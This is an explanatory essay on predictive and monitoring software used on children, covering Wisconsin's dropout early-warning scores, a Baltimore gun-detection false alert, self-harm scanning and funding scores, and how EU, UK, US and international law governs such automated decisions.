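Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, estimating their chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists the main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and test scores in English and mathematics. The system also used the pupil's school and "demographic attributes". The guide doesn't name these attributes, but *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the inputs included race, gender and family income.

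Every year, the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knew. Because eighth-graders take about five years to finish high school, it trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on pupils who were in that grade between 2011 and 2016. The models combined many decision trees, so they weren't interpretable.

The coloured mark beside each pupil's name was red if the score plus a margin of error was below the threshold of 78.5, green if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and yellow otherwise. With a margin of three points, a score of 70 would be red, 77 yellow and 85 green. About 11% of pupils got a red mark each year and 6% a yellow one.

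The margin of error was about three points for nearly every pupil, so it gave staff little information about which predictions were more uncertain. A yellow mark therefore mostly meant that a pupil's score was near the threshold.

Staff also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. For example, a pupil who missed more than 20 days of school was rated high risk for attendance. A counsellor could check the absences and act on them. But the attendance rating came from a fixed rule, so it didn't show how much absence had affected the pupil's score.

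### Good at ranking, poor as a probability

Perdomo and colleagues examined the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders whose later outcomes were known, and found an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils with a green mark graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a yellow mark and just under 70% of those with a red one. The scores therefore separated pupils into groups with very different risks, although most pupils with a red mark graduated on time.

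The scores were much less reliable as probabilities, and consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating on time. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. But roughly 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35 graduated on time, as did roughly 80% of non-white pupils with a score of about 60. A counsellor who believed the department's explanation would have expected most of those white pupils not to graduate on time.

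### Two ways to count false alarms by race

*False Alarm*, a 2023 investigation by the technology news organisation The Markup, reported that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. Citing the state's own analysis, it also reported that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils.

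That seems to conflict with the results of Perdomo and colleagues, which suggest that red marks were wrong more often for white pupils. Both findings could be right, because "false alarm rate" can mean the share of red marks that are wrong or the share of graduates who get a red mark. The example below uses Wisconsin's approximate graduation rates for 2019–20 and invented numbers of red marks.

| | 100 white pupils | 100 Black pupils |
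|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 94 | 75 |
| Get a red mark | 5 | 50 |
| Get a red mark but graduate on time | 4 | 32 |
| Share of red marks that are wrong | 80% | 64% |
| Share of graduates who get a red mark | 4% | 43% |

Which figure matters more depends on what a red mark does. If it gets a pupil a tutor, non-white pupils are at a disadvantage, because a school that starts with the lowest scores will reach white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk. If it mainly makes teachers expect less, it largely harms Black pupils who were going to graduate.

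A spokesperson for the department told The Markup that the analysis wasn't racist but reflected a racist education system, and that this was why the state needed such tools. That is a good reason to measure inequality between groups of pupils, but a weaker one for putting a coloured mark beside a child's name.

### Did a red mark help pupils graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues tested this by comparing pupils just on either side of the threshold between a red and a yellow mark. These pupils are almost identical, so any jump in the graduation rate at the threshold is probably an effect of the mark. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the threshold, a red mark raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the mark may have had no effect. The estimate for a yellow mark compared with a green one was 2.2 points,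 and was also inconclusive.

The Markup's claim that the algorithms "don't work" therefore goes too far. A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The data can't rule out a gain of that size or confirm that there was any gain.

The comparison could also miss some benefits. Staff could see the scores as well as the colours, and a sensible counsellor would treat pupils with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike, even though one was red and the other yellow. The comparison can't show what happened to pupils far below the threshold, who needed help most. The researchers included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, but logging in doesn't mean that anyone acted on the scores.

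Schools lost access to the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils. The department did not mention the investigation or the study in the letter. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of the system.

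### Knowing the school instead of the pupil

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average mathematics scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% with the highest risk scores from each model. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-based model's group.

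The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If extra support raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping the 4,400 pupils in either group will produce about 220 more graduates.

The school-based model does so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. More than two-thirds of pupils at these schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Directing help to schools also allows improvements that can't be made for one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes.

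In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), someone who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee similarly suggested that the state use the algorithms to work out how to improve such schools instead of labelling children. Using a school's record to set its pupils' exam grades, as happened in England, was unfair, but using it to decide where to send tutors is much easier to defend.

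The argument depends on the assumption that help adds five points whoever receives it. If help instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, it would produce about 215 more graduates in the group chosen by the full model and 176 in the other, so individual scores would be useful. Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils at successful schools. In the test data, one pupil in 10 was not at high risk under the school-based model but had less than a 90% chance of graduating under the full one. The researchers warn against applying their conclusions to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

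### Why an accurate prediction may change nothing

Perdomo and colleagues think the main obstacle in Wisconsin was a shortage of effective help for pupils. The department offered training and published a guide that recommended starting with pupils marked in red, but a counsellor with 300 pupils and no tutors can't do much with a better list of who needs help.

A score also adds little if staff already know the facts behind it. A class teacher can notice without software that a pupil has missed 25 days of school. In Wisconsin, however, the main users were high school counsellors planning for new ninth-graders, many of whom they had presumably never met. The scores were probably more useful to them than to teachers who knew the pupils, although the information came from the previous school year.

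A red mark could do harm by lowering teachers' expectations. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in a 2005 review that teachers' expectations usually have small effects on pupils, but may affect stigmatised groups more. The Wisconsin study makes it unlikely that the mark lowered graduation rates overall by more than two percentage points for pupils near the threshold, but it can't show whether extra help for some pupils made up for harm to others.

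### Trials that attached help to the warning

The best evidence for early warnings comes from a system that includes steps for staff to follow after a warning. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, in which staff use attendance, suspensions, grades and credits to identify pupils at risk, then assign them to some form of help and monitor their progress. The researchers randomly chose which of 73 high schools in three Midwestern states would use the system and which would carry on as usual. The trial covered 35,888 pupils in grades 9 and 10, according to Evidence for ESSA, a website that reviews research on education programmes.

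After one year, 10% of pupils in schools with the system were chronically absent and 21% had failed a course, compared with 14% and 26% in schools without it. The system had no detectable effect on suspensions, grade averages or credits earned, according to *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students*, a summary by AIR, the research institute that ran the trial. Perdomo and colleagues mention the lower absence but not the lower rate of course failure, so their account makes the trial sound less encouraging than it was. Still, one year was too short to show whether more pupils would graduate.

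The schools got these results while using little of the system. Only two implemented the full model to a moderate or high degree, and eight gave up during the year, according to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*. Staff turnover, a lack of time and difficulty importing data were common problems. Schools that used more of the system might see larger benefits, or most of the benefit might come from something simple, such as having someone check attendance regularly. The trial can't show which is right, because it tested the warnings and the help together. It also doesn't show that a complex model would do better than a few simple indicators.

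Other trials have been either no more conclusive or less positive. Perdomo and colleagues report that a two-year trial in 41 schools led to similar conclusions as the 73-school trial. At a Dutch university, Plak and colleagues (2022) told student counsellors which first-year students were at risk, and found no reduction in dropout.

### When a score decides a school's budget

Nevada gives schools extra money for pupils it considers at risk. It used to identify them mainly by family income, but switched to a score that predicts whether a pupil is on course to graduate. The score comes from Infinite Campus, a company that sells software for school records. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the number of pupils classed as at risk had fallen sharply, and that some schools serving many poor families had lost funding.

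A score like this can reduce a school's funding because its support is working. Suppose a girl from a poor family attends regularly and gets good grades partly because her school pays for tutoring and a counsellor. Her predicted risk falls, the school loses the extra money, and it may have to cut the support that helped her. Errors are also harder to correct than they were in Wisconsin, where a teacher who thought a score was wrong could help the pupil anyway. When funding depends on the score, an error can leave the school without the money to help.

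### The gun alert that staff had cancelled

Staff have weeks to consider an early-warning score but may have only minutes to consider a gun alert. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, software that searches school camera images for guns, flagged a pupil outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of crisps, but police drew their guns and handcuffed him.

Staff had already cancelled the alert. The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

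| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

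The principal hadn't seen the cancellation. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and 10 from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general wrote that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

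The reviewers therefore recognised the mistake within two minutes, but this made no difference to the pupil. They could cancel the alert in the software but couldn't ensure that everyone who had seen it also saw the cancellation. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

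The principal didn't need the alert that early. Under the school system's procedure, safety staff decide whether to call the police, and other staff receive notifications only "for awareness". Sending those notifications only after a reviewer had confirmed the threat would have prevented this mistake. It would also delay the principal's warning by a minute or two in a real emergency, so the school system would have to weigh that delay against the danger of sending armed officers to an unarmed child.

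The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by sending staff an alert to verify, according to Government Technology. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. Both statements cover only the first step, sending the alert, but the system also includes the people who receive it. The inspector general couldn't confirm that the school system had trained them in person before switching on the software, because there were no attendance records.

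Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to contact the police. If there had been 5,000 alerts, for example, at least 4,950 would have needed no police response. If staff mistakenly passed on one in every thousand of those, officers would have gone to about five false alarms expecting a gun. A county councilman said officials had shown him examples of the system helping prevent bad outcomes, but the published statement gives no details or numbers, so it is hard to judge how much the schools benefit.

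Omnilert attributed the error to the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image, while the inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and movement of the pupil's hand.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects, not race. But software that doesn't consider race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it works less well on images of people with dark skin. To test for this, the school system would have to compare false alarms across groups of pupils. The Black pupil's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys on the bench had been white, which an examination of the software can't show.

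The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November.

### Software that looks for signs of self-harm

Many US schools use software that scans pupils' writing, messages or searches on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. These alerts could do more good than a dropout score, because one correct alert could save a life. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report. Some interviewees said alerts had led them to pupils at risk of suicide whom they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software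 is or whether it reduces self-harm.

The Associated Press reported in 2025 that a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over 10 months. School officials decided that nearly two-thirds were not a problem, including more than 200 from pupils' homework. They took the other 400 or so more seriously. If many of those led to useful conversations, staff might reasonably accept the false alarms.

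Whether an alert helps or harms a pupil depends largely on who responds. A counsellor who asks a girl about a sad poem may embarrass her, but may also learn that she needs help. The harm is far greater if the police come. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested after monitoring software flagged her offensive joke. Monitoring could even make pupils less safe if they stop writing about their distress or searching for help because they know adults may see it.

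Staff also can't assume that a pupil is safe just because there has been no alert. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test of safety filters on conversations between young people and AI systems. The best filter missed about a third of the risky conversations. School monitoring software is different, but it also has to recognise danger in what young people write.

Saha and colleagues also found that evaluations of safeguards for young people often measure technical performance instead of protection from harm. A randomised trial like the one in 73 high schools could measure protection directly. Suicide is too rare for a trial in one district to detect a change in deaths, so the trial would need to cover many districts and also count hospital visits for self-harm, pupils who start treatment and visits by police.

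## What does the law require?

In the European Union, people have the strongest rights when software alone makes a decision about them. Most of those rights no longer apply once a human plays a real part in making the decision, and the EU's AI Act will only partly fill this gap, starting in December 2027. The United States has no general right to an explanation, although courts stopped Arkansas from cutting disabled people's care using an algorithm that state staff couldn't explain. Few of the binding rules in either place mention children.

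### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The rules are stricter for health records and other sensitive data.

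Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article sets no such minimum for decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but legislators choose them. This matters for children because state schools and public agencies usually act under a statute.

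Article 22 doesn't mention children. Recital 71, in the GDPR's introduction, adds that such a measure "should not concern a child" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). But recitals only explain a law and aren't binding, though they can influence how courts interpret it, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, recommended in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that organisations generally avoid relying on the three exceptions to make automated decisions about children, unless, for example, the decision is necessary to protect a child's welfare. It didn't read the recital as an absolute ban, and the guidelines, like the recital, aren't binding. A school that automated its admissions wouldn't break the law just because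 the applicants were 10 years old, but it would find the practice hard to defend to a regulator.

One binding rule about children is in Article 12, which requires organisations to explain their use of personal data in clear and plain language, particularly when they address a child.

### When one organisation scores and another decides

Many schools and agencies buy scores from a company, which can leave nobody responsible for explaining them. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

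If the Court had agreed, the woman could not have got an explanation of her score, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

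The Court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be. In SCHUFA's case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. By that standard, the Spanish police relied heavily on their domestic violence tool, because they nearly always followed it. It would be much harder to say the same of Allegheny County's screeners, who often overrode theirs. Neither comparison is exact, because separate rules govern police data in the EU and the GDPR doesn't apply to a Pennsylvania hotline. The judgment also concerned contracts, so courts might not extend it to a state school that buys dropout scores, even though the gap that worried the Court would be the same there.

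### What an explanation has to contain

The leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet, the assessment company, said it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

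An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

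The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, but ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. People need to be able to understand which of their data the software used and how. An organisation can't avoid this duty by saying its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

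This answer suits parents better than the expert's list would have, since few could use a formula. But a counterfactual can satisfy the Court's test and still leave out the fact most useful for a complaint, as Huang and Grote warned. The words "actually applied" are also a problem for complex models, because a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model did. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) concludes that explanations are feasible only for interpretable models and that the law should limit fully automated decisions to those models. The Court didn't go that far, and it hasn't said whether a list of Shapley values would be acceptable.

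Companies can't refuse to explain an automated decision just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much to disclose. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

The customer had a right to this explanation because the decision was automated. Organisations can therefore avoid much of the burden by involving a person, so regulators have had to decide how much that person must do.

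### How much a reviewer has to do

According to the 2017 guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a person. The person's review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), sets out practical questions for judging whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful. Its main test is whether reviewers can consider relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't. If they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, software treats an empty address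 field as suspicious, although the person's address is secret for their own protection. A school reviewer might similarly recognise that a pupil with no recorded address lives in a refuge.

The draft also covers the reviewer's workload, authority, training and support, and the order in which information appears on the screen. It warns that an assessor who has interviewed a job applicant may drop her doubts after seeing that an algorithm gave the applicant 9 out of 10, because a number looks more exact than an impression.

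The authority doesn't assume that involving people is always better, because reviewers have their own prejudices and asking a family for more information can be intrusive. It also warns that a well-designed review can distract from the possibility that the decision is unethical no matter who makes it. Meeting these criteria would not guarantee that reviewers catch errors.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

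In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus package to amend the GDPR so that organisations could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. Industry groups welcomed the clarification. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argued in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation by designing its service to depend on it.

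The change would probably affect private schools and insurers more than state schools, which rarely decide about pupils under a contract. It may never happen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) suggests that the member states had removed it from their first compromise draft by early 2026. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists changes on research, sensitive data and data breaches, but none to Article 22. In late November, negotiations were still on hold until the European Parliament adopted its own position, so the present article remains in force.

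### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems by how they are used, and most of its duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. In education, systems are high-risk if they are used to decide who gets into a school or course, evaluate what pupils have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Other high-risk uses include triage of emergency patients, ranking of emergency calls, and decisions by public authorities about essential benefits and services.

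A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a minor job, such as sorting documents, but not if it profiles people. Scoring individual applicants or patients nearly always involves profiling. Some systems described earlier are hard to classify. The list doesn't include child-protection screening, so a tool like Allegheny County's would count as high-risk only if a court read the entry on public services broadly. It is also unclear whether a dropout score counts as assessing a pupil's appropriate level of education.

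Medical software usually becomes high-risk by another route. If it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply too. This covers most software that helps to diagnose patients, including software that checks X-rays for pneumonia.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. It adopted that part on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and the change took effect in July. The table shows the new dates for the duties most relevant here.

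| Duty | Listed uses, such as admissions and emergency triage | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Developers consider likely harm to under-18s (Article 9) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Developers design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Users assign trained reviewers with authority (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Users tell people that the system helps decide about them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | No such duty |
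| Public bodies and private providers of public services assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 2 December 2027 | No such duty |
| Users explain a decision on request (Article 86) | 2 December 2027 (see below) | No such duty |

Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer has to make this possible, and the hospital or school has to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that the reviewers catch errors.

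Article 86 goes further than the GDPR because it covers decisions that people make with the help of software. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's start date is slightly uncertain. A lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it isn't in the chapter that the EU postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so a family shouldn't count on the earlier date.

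The right to an explanation under Article 86 doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If pneumonia software marks a girl's X-ray, her parent won't be able to use Article 86 to learn what part the software played, although medical law may require the doctor to give an explanation.

Little else in the Act concerns children. When developers assess risks, they must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, but this duty doesn't clearly require them to test it on children or publish the results.

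### Two bans already in force

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if a system seriously distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover a talking toy that dares children to do something dangerous, but not an unfair admissions score, because the score doesn't manipulate the child.

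The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school can't use cameras to judge from pupils' faces whether they are bored. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It therefore doesn't cover software that scans pupils' writing for signs of self-harm, and even if it did, the safety exception might apply.

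### One pupil refused a school place

Suppose Lena, who is 10, applies to a popular state secondary school in an EU country. Software trained on earlier pupils' results predicts how well each applicant will do, and the school offers places to those who score at least 65. Lena scores 61. Her old school recorded 18 days of unexplained absence, although she spent 13 of those days in hospital.

In the first version of the story, the computer sends the refusals and no staff member looks at them. Article 22 applies, since a refused school place is a significant decision. A state school can't easily rely on a contract, and consent means little if the alternative is no chance of a place. The refusal is therefore lawful only if a law authorises automated admissions. Even with such a law, Lena's parents can demand an explanation that meets the Court's standard, for example that she would have scored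 67 with only five days of absence. They can also have the absences corrected. Whether anyone must then reconsider her application depends on the safeguards in that law.

In the second version, a teacher signs 200 refusals in three hours, or one every 54 seconds, having seen only names and scores. Her approval is a token gesture under the regulators' guidance, so Lena should have the same rights as before. But Lena's parents would have trouble proving how little the teacher checked, because the letter carries her signature. They would need to know how long she spent, what she saw and how often she had changed a result, and they may have to ask the regulator to find out.

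In the third version, the teacher, who has the authority to admit Lena, reads her file, phones her mother and decides that other applicants have a stronger claim. The decision is no longer solely automated, so Lena loses the protection of Article 22 and the clear right to an explanation of the score. She can still see her personal data and have errors corrected. From December 2027, the school will have to tell the family that it used AI and, if they ask, explain the AI's role.

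| What happened | Article 22 applies | GDPR explanation of the score | AI Act explanation from December 2027 | Right to correct the absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer sent the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the GDPR doesn't already provide it | Yes |
| Teacher signed without checking | Yes, if the family can prove it | Yes, if the family can prove it | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher reviewed the case properly | No | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes |

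If the school bought the score from a company, the SCHUFA judgment might also help in the third version, but only if the teacher relied strongly on the score. A teacher who really weighed up the whole file probably didn't rely on it that strongly.

The last row also applies only if the software counts as AI. Staff could instead have written a fixed rule that deducted a point for every two absences. The AI Act generally doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, while Article 22 covers any automated decision, however simple. With a fixed rule and a conscientious teacher, neither law would guarantee Lena an explanation of the refusal, so she would have to rely on national law, which in many countries requires public authorities to give reasons.

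The AI Act's transitional rules exempt most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, by which time Lena would probably have spent several years at another school.

Even a full explanation wouldn't get her a place if her absences were correct and the school properly applied a lawful threshold, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would give her a right to a different result. Neither law specifies which predictions are a fair basis for choosing between 10-year-olds.

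### The United Kingdom's new rules

If Lena lived in England, the school could automate her refusal more easily. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles appear in the UK's version of the GDPR, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

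Under the new rules, organisations no longer need a contract, consent or specific legal authority for most significant automated decisions. They still need an ordinary lawful reason for using the data, and they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The older restrictions remain only where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. The school could probably automate Lena's score if it used only her marks and attendance, but the older restrictions would apply if it used the reason for her hospital stay.

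Lena might be better off in England in one respect, because the right to human intervention there applies to every significant automated decision. In the EU, a law that authorises such a decision can set its own safeguards. But an EU school might not have had the power to let a computer make the decision at all. None of the four articles mentions children.

A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases meet that test, so the rule could become tighter or looser without a new Act.

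In 2020, Ofqual maintained that its exam grades didn't involve automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part, according to an ICO statement at the time. Under the new wording, pupils could have argued that teachers helped supply the data but didn't help make the decision.

### The algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas

In the United States, some of the strongest protection has come from much older law. Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed, so they can live at home instead of in an institution. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to recommend how many hours of care they needed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours a week.

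The state then introduced an algorithm. A nurse still visited and worked through a long questionnaire, but the software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a set number of care hours. Dobbs's care fell to 32 hours a week, although her condition hadn't improved. The nurse couldn't tell her why and had no power to change the result, as Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018).

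Other people had lost hours too, and Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. His team found that small differences in the answers could move someone into a category with far fewer hours. One assessor recorded no foot problems for a man because his foot had been amputated.

The software also contained errors. The company that installed it had used a version that didn't properly account for diabetes. A separate mistake in how it handled cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. The lawsuits revealed these errors. The people affected couldn't have found them from their letters, and the officials who defended the system hadn't found them either.

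In 2016, a federal judge found that Arkansas's letters didn't explain the cuts well enough to satisfy due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away a benefit. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued in state court. In May 2018, a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because officials hadn't properly told the public about the new method when they consulted on it. The state tried to bring the system back through an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. Arkansas moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

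The state wanted an algorithm because nurses using their own judgement could give different hours of care to people with the same needs, and a fixed method should treat them alike. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the method, defended it as a fair way to share out limited care. But consistency only helps if the rule is right, and this one applied the same mistake to everyone with cerebral palsy.

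The judgments were narrower than many accounts suggest. The state lost because it hadn't consulted the public properly or explained its decisions, and a state that did both could still cut people's care. No court barred states from using an algorithm to allocate care, or decided how many hours Dobbs needed. The constitutional right to due process binds only public authorities, so a patient refused treatment by a private insurer would need to rely on a different law.

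### American rules since Arkansas

A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools that support their decisions about patients use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that do. These duties have applied since 1 May 2025.

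Because the list includes age, the rule could help children. For example, a hospital whose tool judged toddlers by an adult's normal heart rate would have a reason to check it. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to tell a family about the software or explain its output, and "reasonable efforts" may mean little in a small clinic. A model can also discriminate without using any of the listed inputs, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

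A federal privacy law known as FERPA lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct errors. That could help if a score predicting whether the child will drop out was based on a wrong attendance record. But FERPA doesn't give parents a right to know how the score was calculated.

State laws differ widely. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional decide whether care is medically necessary, so they can't leave that decision to AI. The state's privacy regulator has also made rules for businesses that use automated technology in important decisions, including decisions about education and healthcare. From January 2027, these businesses must notify people, offer many of them a way to opt out, and explain the logic on request. The rules don't cover state schools or other public agencies. Since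 January 2026, healthcare providers in Texas have had to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have given people reasons for adverse decisions, a chance to correct their data and an appeal to a person where feasible. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. Federal pressure may weaken such laws further. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order alone can't repeal them.

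### Children's rights in international law

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds every UN member except the United States, which has not ratified it. Governments must make a child's best interests a primary consideration in decisions about the child. Children who can form their own views have a right to express them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. The Convention specifically gives children the chance to be heard in administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative.

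This comes closer to what Lena needs than much of data protection law does. She gets no hearing if a system refuses her a place without asking about her absences, but she gets at least an indirect one if a teacher phones her mother. The Convention applies whether or not the decision was automated, so it covers the third version of her story as well as the first.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is difficult to enforce because families can rely on it directly in court in some countries but not in others. Scotland made it part of domestic law in 2024, but England hasn't. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights contains similar rights for children and binds national authorities when they apply EU law. A lawyer could therefore use the Charter to support a strict reading of Article 22 of the GDPR when the person affected is a child.

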